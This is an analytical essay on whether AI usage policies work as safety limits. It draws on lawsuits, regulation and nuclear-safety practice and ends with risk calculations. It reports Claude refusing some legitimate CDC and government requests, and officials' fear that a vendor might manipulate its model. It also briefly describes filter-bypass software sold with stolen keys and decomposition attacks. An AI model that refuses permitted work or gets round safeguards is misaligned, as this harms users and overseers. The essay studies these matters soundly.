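In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the case became public the following month. Microsoft alleged that they had stolen customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI service, which sells OpenAI's models, and resold access with software that bypassed the content filters. Buyers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

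Microsoft obtained an injunction against misuse, but the suit is weak evidence that usage policies are enforceable. Microsoft relied mainly on laws against computer misuse, circumvention of digital locks and racketeering. The defendants used stolen keys, so they were intruders rather than customers who had broken the rules. A customer who made the same images with their own key would have been harder to sue under the computer-misuse statute.

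The same distinction would matter if Anthropic sued the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude. A claim that they broke its ban on training competitors would rest on the kind of term that Henderson and Lemley consider weakest. Anthropic would have a stronger claim based on false identities and stolen payment cards, though an American judgment is hard to collect in China.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

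The best-known legal fight over AI usage terms in 2026 was between Anthropic and the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

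Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting cases in the Northern District of California, called the policy "a purely contractual limit" in the background to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

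Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The weapons argument is fairly close to an engineer's reason for an operating limit, since Anthropic based it on training and testing the model. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

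The department believed that elected leaders and the military should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A military can reasonably object to having to do that in the middle of an operation. Officials also feared that a company with moral objections might tamper with its product. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026), a government lawyer told Lin that the department worried Anthropic would manipulate the software so that it didn't work as expected.

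On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March.

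Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge his actions in different courts. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before her. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war.

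On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had retreated from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access Claude once the department was running it. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

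On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case has broader wording and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself and that these had stopped government tasks more than once. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas pointed out that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

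The two courts also saw the same incidents differently. Katsas cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which he said had left the department unsure whether the model would perform. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about that use, but Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department he had no objection. Lin also described Claude refusing some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

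Lin's description of the incidents seems more persuasive because it is more detailed, but the majority had a point about built-in restrictions, since a model that refuses a request can hold up an operation and a contract clause can't. The clause mattered because Anthropic was willing to lose the customer over it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break.

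The military kept using Claude during a six-month phase-out, including to choose targets in the war with Iran. Anthropic would probably not have known if anyone had broken either of the two limits in that time.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons. Because Anthropic was not suing over a breach, the courts also did not decide whether it could have won damages or an injunction if the department had accepted the two limits and then broken them. Lin noted that both sides agreed the department was free to choose another supplier. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the statute did not authorise the designation, and so did not address the free-speech question.

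On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggested that it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive.

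### Does forbidding a use make the user responsible?

The terms usually shift risk from the provider to its users. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 AI tools. Nearly all let the provider demand compensation from a user who breaks certain promises, such as a promise not to infringe copyright. A substantial majority rule out negligence claims against the provider and cap damages. These clauses generally don't bind a stranger whom the user harms, and the provider can recover only what the user can afford to pay.

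OpenAI relied on its terms in defending a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had designed it carelessly. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that, so far as anyone could identify a cause, the harm came at least partly from his "misuse" of the product. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards.

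This defence has problems. Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had a written rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm, which suggests that it foresaw that use. The parents also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. In addition, California generally lets minors back out of contracts.

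OpenAI's other main argument, that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, doesn't depend on the terms. The parents replied, in effect, that ChatGPT had also kept talking to him about suicide. A jury can weigh those conversations as evidence of how the safeguards worked, whereas the clause shows only what OpenAI told users not to do. The clause might still matter if a jury divided the blame, because California lets juries reduce damages for the injured person's share of fault.

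European law addresses forbidden uses more directly. The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must assess the risks of both, so they can't leave out a foreseeable misuse just by forbidding it.

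The European Commission took a similar line in its February 2025 guidelines on the practices that the Act bans outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. It expects providers to prohibit these practices in their terms of use, but doing so does not replace their other duties. It also expects them to build in effective safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as this is feasible and proportionate.

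In some cases an exclusion does move responsibility. If a company changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats that company as the new provider. The original provider must normally give the new one information and technical access, but not if it had clearly ruled out converting the system to a high-risk use.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models contain a broader exception. If a developer clearly excludes a model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product sold there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. These exceptions depend on another business taking over the legal duties, and there is usually no such business when an anonymous person misuses a chatbot.

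### Can a developer be penalised for not enforcing its policy?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, is the most likely body to hold an AI company to its usage policy. A usage policy tells users what they may not do, so failing to enforce it doesn't automatically deceive anyone. The company takes on more legal risk if it also tells the public that it enforces the policy. In 2024 the FTC accused NGL Labs, the maker of an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely claiming that its AI moderation filtered out bullying. NGL agreed to pay $5 million.

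The FTC can also call a practice unfair without pointing to a broken promise. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The women whose photographs Grok altered could not have avoided the harm by reading xAI's policy, but the FTC would still have to prove that the injury was substantial and that the benefits didn't outweigh it.

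The FTC has begun to look at AI developers' safety practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models.

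A subpoena only demands evidence, so the inquiries do not establish that an unenforced usage policy is deceptive. If the FTC did take that view, it might create a bad incentive, because a developer could lower its legal risk by promising less. A developer that published a model with no rules on harmful use, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, would have no such promise to break.

Some laws avoid this problem by making enforcement a duty. The California AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley cite as an example of lawmakers relying on terms, requires large providers to include a licence condition that licensees preserve the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A provider that breaks the Act faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

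The EU's Digital Services Act requires the online services it covers to apply their own restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, and regulators can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover if they don't. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers chatbots, which write their own replies instead of passing on what other people have written.

### Who binds whom

The state imposes Licence Condition 23 on the operator of a British nuclear plant, and a customer who wants more electricity can't negotiate it away. An AI usage policy, by contrast, is imposed on the user by the developer, which can waive a rule for a customer it wants to keep. Anthropic waived most of its rules for the Department of Defense, and when it kept two, the US government used its own power against the company.

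The state binds AI users directly through criminal law. Hacking a hospital or building a biological weapon is a crime whatever the terms allow, and whether or not they form a valid contract. But the police mostly act after a crime, and a criminal who uses a chatbot is hard to identify without the developer's help.

The laws closest to a plant licence, such as the EU's rules on foreseeable misuse and California's 96-hour rule, apply to the developer. They are narrower than a licence because California's rule covers only the marking of AI-generated content, and the EU's duty to assess foreseeable misuse covers high-risk systems rather than every use of a chatbot. A user who breaks a usage policy has no general duty to report it, whereas a plant operator must report its more serious breaches.

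## Does a usage rule meet the tests for an operating limit?

ONR gives its inspectors a checklist for judging whether a plant's operating limits are sound. Eight of its tests apply to an AI developer's rules with little adjustment. Rules about who may use a model do fairly well on these tests, but rules about what the user intends do badly.

A sound operating limit comes from the safety case and serves only safety, so a limit that protects a commercial target does not qualify. Limits also differ from instructions: a cap of one can per glovebox is a limit, while the steps for moving a can in are instructions and belong in a separate document. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* adds that limits must describe states that someone can verify. The wording should be unambiguous, without qualifiers such as "approximately", and operators should be able to check the limit directly where possible.

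The limit also needs enough margin that a measurement error can't make a breach look like compliance, and a surveillance requirement that specifies what staff must check and how often. The licensee should grade its limits so that the most important get the most attention. To change a limit, it should follow the same kind of process as for a change to the plant and justify the new figure in the safety case.

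The table applies these tests to four of Anthropic's rules. The verdicts are judgements, and some could move a step either way.

| Test | Ban on weapons work | Regional restriction | Identity-checked tier for security researchers | Human review of high-risk advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from a safety case | No | No | No | No |
| A limit, not an instruction | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Unambiguous | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
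| Checkable | No | Partly | Mostly | Only by the customer |
| Has a margin | In some fields | No | Partly | No |
| Linked to surveillance | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Graded by importance | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Changed only under control | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

All four rules fail the first test, because Anthropic has published no analysis showing that Claude is safe enough if people follow them. The regional restriction is the hardest to count as a safety limit, because one of Anthropic's stated reasons for it is to stop companies in unsupported regions from using Claude to compete with American and allied companies.

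Outsiders can't tell how carefully Anthropic controls changes to its Usage Policy, which it calls "a living document". Its emails to customers about changes don't show that anyone checked the effect on safety. ONR also leaves most changes to the licensee, but it inspects how the licensee makes them, and no regulator routinely does that for a usage policy.

### Rules about purpose

The weapons clause forbids an aim, which is not a state that anyone can verify. Most of what the clause covers, such as building and testing a device, happens where Anthropic can't see it. The wording is clear enough for someone who asks for a bomb design, but less clear for a company that sells motors to drone makers, some of whom sell to armies.

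Anthropic's usage policy has something like a margin in a few fields. Real-time filters block some outputs on dangerous subjects such as cyberattack, and Anthropic notes that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The filters therefore stop some permitted uses, much as a reactor's protection system acts before the coolant reaches the safety limit. The written policy gives the ban on nuclear weapons the same standing as the ban on spam, but the filters add a kind of grading because Anthropic uses them only in selected fields. Anthropic's staff also monitor for breaches, but the company doesn't publish what they check, how often, or what counts as a pass.

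The rule on high-risk advice is closer to an instruction than a limit, since it requires the customer to have a qualified person review each recommendation. Anthropic could rewrite it as a limit, such as "no unreviewed dose may reach a patient". A hospital could check that from its own records, but the policy doesn't require it to keep those records, and Anthropic can't check for itself.

The reviewer must also "meaningfully" review the recommendation, and ONR warns against qualifiers of that sort. A doctor who approves 200 suggestions an hour has arguably reviewed them all. The rule has no margin, because if the reviewer misses an error, nothing else in the rule stops the advice from reaching the patient. It does have some grading, since it covers only certain areas and exempts some decisions that go wholly in a person's favour, but an exam grade needs the same review as a drug dose.

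### Rules about who and where

The regional restriction sets a 50% ownership threshold, and company registers can often show whether a company is above or below it. Anthropic added the threshold in September 2025 because restricting access by location alone had not worked. It said some groups had kept using its services through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

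Anthropic's ban covers any company whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, and crossing the 50% ownership threshold is one case of that. A company that is 45% owned from China might or might not be covered. The threshold has no margin around it. The rule also treats a student who wants help with an essay the same way as a military laboratory. Anthropic checks identities when an account looks suspicious, but has announced no regular check on everyone else.

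The third rule meets the tests best. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes Claude's cybersecurity filters for approved professionals, in three tiers. Defense Access is for people who protect systems, Red Team Access is for people who attack them with permission, and Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. An organisation may have up to 75 users with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access. If it exceeds a cap on Anthropic's own platform, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back within it.

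Of the four rules, this one is closest to the cap on cans in a glovebox, and it is better in one respect because software does the counting and imposes the consequence. But Anthropic doesn't explain the figures, and no public calculation shows why the cap is 25 and not 50.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Firms applying for Red Team Access need controls such as staff background checks, and proof that testing is their real work, such as an accreditation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

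The program also has some margin against key theft. Until 15 December 2026, members with Defense Access may use access keys only if the keys expire within seven days, and after that they may not use them at all. Anthropic's September report describes a stolen key that attackers used for about three weeks. Under this rule, that key would have stopped working much sooner, although an attacker with enough access to the customer's systems could have stolen the next one.

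The program explicitly ties access to surveillance, since members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, so Anthropic doesn't offer the program there by default. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, which weakens the check on them.

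Even this program relies partly on trust. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and in-house attack teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but an attacker can leave that intent unstated. OpenAI's equivalent also combines requirements that can be checked with ones that rely on trust. Individual members had to have a hardware security key by 1 October 2026 to keep their access, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, and that is easy to check. But the contract also restricts verified customers to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" purposes, in OpenAI's words, and having a hardware key is not evidence that a customer's purposes meet that description.

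### Can a conversation stand in for a purpose?

Plant operators can't always measure the quantity they need to control either. No instrument in a reactor's control room shows how close the fuel rods are to the onset of a steam film. The NRC-published Bases for Watts Bar Unit 1, a reactor in Tennessee, call this onset "not a directly measurable parameter". Operators monitor reactor power and coolant temperature and pressure instead.

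Analysts connect these readings to the fuel with a correlation, a formula fitted to laboratory tests on heated rods. It gives the heat flow at which the film would form in given conditions. For one type of fuel at Watts Bar, that heat flow must be at least 1.23 times the actual one. This margin covers uncertainty in the plant's readings, the fuel's dimensions and the computer codes. The formula is valid only in the range the tests covered. If the pressure falls below that range, analysts use another formula and a minimum ratio of 1.3, or 1.45 at the lowest pressures.

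ONR calls a stand-in like this a surrogate parameter. The safety case has to justify it and define an unambiguous relationship between the surrogate and the quantity that matters. Operators must be able to tell definitively whether they are complying, and they must get adequate warning before they cross the limit and a clear indication when they have crossed it.

A developer that screens conversations to enforce a rule about purpose uses the words as a proxy for the purpose. The proxy is ambiguous because a defender and an attacker can make the same request, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape immunity need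 the answer.

Screening more of the conversation helps only up to a point, because the user supplies all of it and an attacker can invent a job and an employer. Wybitul also describes decomposition attacks, in which the attacker breaks a harmful question into several ordinary ones and combines the answers.

Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers account for 100 out of a million conversations about security, and that a filter flags 95% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 attackers' conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be a real breach. The filter may still be well worth having, but it can't establish whether a particular user is complying.

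When a surrogate measurement is uncertain, a reactor operator widens the margin and accepts some needless shutdowns. A developer can similarly block everything the filter flags, but this would also block the 10,000 legitimate users, some of whom will be defending hospitals or banks against the same attackers.

The tests on heated rods remain valid as long as the plant uses the same fuel in the same conditions, because coolant does not adapt to the instruments that monitor it. But attackers learn which wording triggers a filter and avoid it, so the 95% detection rate that a developer measured last month may be lower this month.

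Screening is a much better surrogate when the harm happens inside the session. If Claude is breaking into a company's network, the developer can see this in the traffic and doesn't need to guess what the user wants. A conversation about weapons, however, may look the same whatever the user plans to do.

Identity can also serve as a surrogate for purpose. Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories and requiring proof of identity or a professional certificate for the riskier ones. A virology question might need a biosafety certificate. Basic identity checks would cost less than $2 per user, and Wybitul estimates that even a crude version covering every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. No one has tested the scheme as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests also reviewing each customer's intended use, as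 universities do for research that could be misused.

A certificate is harder to fake than a claim made in a chat, but it shows that someone is trained, not what they intend to do. The state-supported toxin researchers Anthropic banned in May 2026 might have passed a qualifications check, but Anthropic still would not have known what their governments would do with the findings.

### Employees and adversaries

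A nuclear licensee chooses the people who work within its limits. ONR expects it to train them until they understand the reasons for the limits, to keep the rules available where they work, and to give responsibility for the most important rules to people it has formally authorised. An AI developer knows many users only by an email address and a payment card. It can't train them, and many will never read its policy.

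ONR doesn't assume that trained staff always obey rules. Its *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) says inspectors should check whether the licensee has considered deliberate violations as well as errors. But the workers at Tokaimura didn't want to start a chain reaction, so they would have had no reason to defeat a tank shaped to prevent one, whereas someone who wants a weapon has a reason to defeat every safeguard.

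Layered safeguards can protect less against an attacker than against a worker's mistakes. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent. A worker's mistake gets past both one time in 10,000. An attacker can keep trying until they find a way past the first safeguard, then reuse it, so each later attempt has a one in 100 chance of success.

Controls that rely on promises are especially likely to fail together. ONR warns licensees against claiming a high level of protection from several supposedly independent administrative controls, because human actions often depend on each other in ways that are hard to spot. A signed contract and a statement of intended use look like two controls on an AI user, but the user can get past both with the same lie.

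Most users are not attackers, and the plant comparison suits some of them well. A hospital that skips the required human review to save time behaves much like JCO, the company that ran the Tokaimura plant. The hospital has staff, managers and a reputation, and it doesn't want to hurt its patients. The comparison fits the weapons clause worst, because the people who matter most there are those who intend to break it.

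### The nuclear security comparison

Nuclear plants plan for people who want to cause harm, but under security rules instead of operating limits. American regulations set out a design basis threat, which NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines as a description of the adversary that a security system must protect against. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes attackers who are well trained and willing to die, may use deception, explosives and cyberattacks, and may have help from an insider. Plants must be able to defend against this threat "with high assurance", as NRC puts it.

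Stealing plutonium is a crime, but a nuclear licensee's security plan must still protect against theft. If AI misuse is comparable to a nuclear security problem, a usage policy has roughly the same role as the law against theft. It gives the developer grounds to act against people who break it, but the developer still has to design safeguards on the assumption that some people will ignore it.

A design basis threat also defines how much protection is enough, since designers don't have to stop an adversary stronger than the one it describes. Anthropic in effect defined such a threat for biology when it aimed its classifier at novices, but it chose that threat itself. In the United States, the NRC writes the threat for nuclear licensees and reviews the threat environment every year.

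Nuclear security also depends on licensing the people who hold dangerous material. The American rules cover plutonium and enriched uranium both in transport and at fixed sites, and they distinguish large amounts from those of "moderate" or "low" strategic significance. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added security requirements for other high-risk radioactive material, according to its report *Protecting Our Nation*. Anthropic's three cyber tiers similarly apply stricter checks to more dangerous access.

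The comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a holder who passes some on has less left, but a verified user can pass on Claude's answer and still have it. A plant also keeps the public out, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model wants millions of strangers to use it every day. In that respect the developer is more like a shop that sells chemicals than a vault. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses that model.

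### Purpose rules in plants and professions

A defender of usage policies could reply that plants and professions use purpose-based rules too. Plant staff may switch off a safety system to test or repair it, but not to keep production going. American doctors may prescribe opioids only for a legitimate medical purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries keep toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Nobody can measure intention in these cases, but few people would abolish the rules for that reason.

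A rule that mentions purpose can still be useful, as the reply says, but each of these rules also controls something that people can count. A reactor with one feed pump out for maintenance might have 24 hours to restore it, whatever the operators' reasons. Investigators can compare a doctor's prescriptions with those of colleagues, and the doctor can lose their licence. The Convention allows only types and quantities of chemicals that fit the peaceful purpose, and inspectors visit declared sites. Its schedules list specific compounds and the chemicals used to make them. Wybitul cites these schedules as evidence that experts can sometimes break a broad danger down into parts that are easier to control.

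ONR sets similar conditions for accepting rules that depend on human action. The licensee must first show that engineered protection isn't reasonably practicable, and then that people can and will do what the safety case assumes. The more the safety case relies on people, the more evidence the licensee needs. Where possible, the licensee should test the arrangement in a simulator or on the plant.

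Anthropic's rule on human review could meet much of what the tests for an operating limit require. The customer is often a known business, the reviewer may hold a professional licence, and a hospital could log who approved each dose and audit a sample. The weapons clause is much further from meeting them, because a request for flight-control code involves no quantity that an inspector could compare with a peaceful need, and the person asking may have no licence to lose.

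## Can an ALARP argument take credit for a usage rule?

A usage rule that fails the tests for an operating limit can still stop some people from doing what it forbids, and a developer may want its safety case to reflect that. How much credit the case can take depends on what the developer claims the rule does. The developer might claim that the rule defines normal use, meaning the uses the developer intends and has assessed, or that it limits what can happen, so the argument can leave out forbidden uses.

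The claim about normal use is reasonable. If a developer has assessed its model as a coding assistant and a tax adviser, and its policy forbids weapons work, anyone relying on the safety case knows that it offers no assurance about weapons work. The cap of one can in a glovebox has the same function. But the cap doesn't physically keep a second can out, and ONR's term "operating rule" covers the engineering and management measures that keep a plant safe if a fault occurs, as well as the limits of normal operation. The cap alone would define normal work in the glovebox but wouldn't protect against a miscount.

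### Breaking the rule as an initiating fault

A plant's analysts include the breach itself as an initiating fault, an event that the safety case assumes can happen. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) sorts human failures by their place in an accident. A technician who miscalibrates a gauge leaves a weakness that nobody notices until something else goes wrong. A worker who carries in one can too many starts a fault. An operator who misreads an alarm makes an existing fault worse. ONR expects analysts to consider all three kinds, and to include both honest mistakes and violations, which it defines as deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule.

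For the extra can, the analysts estimate how often workers will miscount, list what would catch the mistake, and ask what more the licensee could reasonably do. A developer could do the same for users who want help with a weapon, estimating how many will try, how many will get past the filters, and how much harm they might then do. A developer that treats weapons work as outside the envelope does not do this analysis.

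According to ONR, a human action can count as an administrative control if it reduces how often a fault starts or changes which faults analysts regard as credible. An AI developer makes the second kind of claim when it says nobody will build weapons with its model because its policy forbids it. ONR wants more evidence the more a safety case relies on people, so a claim that a rule removes a hazard completely would need the most evidence.

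Developers' own records also count against exclusion. ONR expects a licensee to take any breach into account in the safety cases for the plant concerned and its other plants. By that standard, the safety case for every current Claude model would have to reflect Anthropic's six known instances of weapons software. Anthropic could then hardly call weapons work an incredible event.

### How far the duty reaches

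The ALARP duty covers only foreseeable risks within the duty holder's control or influence. A developer that bans a use has already foreseen it, which weakens any argument that misuse is the user's responsibility. Nobody needs to have been harmed yet, because ONR counts the possibility of harm. ONR also reads recent court judgments on the 1974 Act as obliging employers to think deliberately about risks that aren't obvious, including risks from people who act outside their training and procedures.

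A developer that hosts its model can refuse any request, so it controls much of what happens even though it doesn't control the user's intentions. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control, but it chose to publish them, so a safety case written before release would have to cover what people might do with the weights afterwards.

The timing of a safety case therefore matters. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, the case starts with development and continues until the system goes out of service. A developer that starts its case only after release can describe a risk as beyond its influence even if it could have reduced that risk a year earlier.

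ONR applies a similar boundary to costs. A duty holder may count the costs it bears itself, including lost profit. If identity checks drive customers away, the developer can count the lost revenue, but apparently not the inconvenience to customers. ONR also expects duty holders to consider whether a safeguard creates new risks, for example by acting when it shouldn't. If a filter could lock a hospital's security staff out of a model during an attack, the developer would have to weigh that risk against the one the filter removes.

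The 1974 Act covers every employer in Great Britain, but it is unclear whether a court would treat a stranger's attack as a risk arising from a developer's undertaking. A developer can still choose to use the ALARP standard in its argument, as Feakins and colleagues suggest.

### What an unmeasured rule does to the calculation

The annual risk from a prohibited use can be written as a product:

annual risk = N × (1 − c) × q × h × L

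Here N is the number of prohibited attempts people would make in a year without the rule, and c is the share the rule prevents. Each attempt has a chance q of getting past the technical safeguards. An attempt that gets past them has a chance h of leading to harm, and L is the monetary loss if harm occurs.

In an invented case, there are 100 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of passing the safeguards. Each attempt that passes has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of £10 billion. If the usage rule prevents none of these attempts, about five a year get through, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 100 each year, and the expected loss is £100 million a year.

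The developer is considering a further safeguard, perhaps an identity check on everyone who asks about certain subjects. It would halve the risk and cost £200 million a year. If the usage rule prevents nothing, the safeguard removes £50 million of risk a year and fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the developer must still adopt it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.

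No legal ruling sets how much disproportion counts as gross. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public a factor of about two if the risk is low and around ten if it is higher. With a factor of ten, the developer must be willing to spend up to £500 million a year to remove £50 million of risk, so it must adopt the safeguard.

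| Share of attempts the rule prevents (c) | Annual risk before the safeguard | Risk the safeguard removes | Most the developer must spend | Verdict on a £200m safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100m | £50m | £500m | Must adopt |
| 0.3 | £70m | £35m | £350m | Must adopt |
| 0.6 | £40m | £20m | £200m | On the line |
| 0.95 | £5m | £2.5m | £25m | May reject |
| 1 | £0 | £0 | £0 | May reject |

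The verdict changes at c = 0.6, although the model, the filters and the attackers are the same in every row and only the assumption about obedience differs. A developer that has never measured c therefore decides the verdict by choosing a value for it. Leaving the prohibited use out of the safety case has the same effect as setting c to 1, which makes even a safeguard costing £1 grossly disproportionate.

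A high value of c can also reduce what the developer must spend in two ways, by lowering the risk and by lowering the factor applied to it. At c = 0.95 the developer might argue that the risk is now low enough for Locke's factor of two to apply instead of ten. The most it must spend would then fall to £5 million, a hundredth of the original figure.

Some decisions don't depend on the exact value of c. If the same safeguard cost £20 million a year, the developer would have to adopt it unless the rule prevented more than 96% of attempts. If it cost £600 million, the developer could reject it even if the rule prevented none. Between those costs, the decision depends on c, which hasn't been measured, and these are probably the cases people argue about.

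ONR accepts calculations like this only in support of a reasoned argument, and it expects analysts to test how the answer changes with uncertain inputs, which in this case change it completely. ONR also doesn't let a cost-benefit calculation justify an intolerable risk. If the rule prevented nothing and the developer adopted the safeguard, the chance of a catastrophe would still be one in 200 each year, and a regulator might refuse to accept that risk, however much the next safeguard cost.

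N is also hard to estimate, because a developer's logs contain the attempts people made despite the rule, so the count already reflects any deterrent effect. A developer that logs 100 attempts, claims that its rule prevents 95% and enters five in the calculation has counted the rule twice. To use c correctly, it would need to know how many people would have tried without the rule, which no log records. It is safer to start from the logged attempts, add an allowance for unlogged ones, and claim no further credit for the rule.

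### Who ignores the rule

The calculation above treats every attempt as equally dangerous, but a rule is unlikely to stop people at random. It mostly stops those who would mind losing their account or who hadn't realised the use was forbidden.

If the rule prevents 95 of the 100 attempts but the other five carry 90% of the hazard, the rule removes only 10% of the risk. The developer still faces a risk of £90 million a year, not £5 million, and must spend up to £450 million to halve it, so the £200 million safeguard is required again. The correct value of c is the share of the hazard that the rule removes (0.1 here), not the share of attempts it prevents (0.95).

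For five attempts out of 100 to account for 90% of the hazard, each must be about 170 times as dangerous as each of the other 95. Two smaller differences could multiply to give that ratio. The people who ignore the rule could be eight times as likely to get past the filters, because they keep trying, and 21 times as likely to do harm afterwards, because they meant to.

The verdict changes well before that point. The developer must adopt the safeguard if the five attempts account for more than 40% of the hazard, which they do if each is more than about 13 times as dangerous as each of the others. To reject the safeguard, the developer would have to show that people who ignore a ban on weapons work are less than about 13 times as dangerous as people who give up when they read it, and I doubt any developer could.

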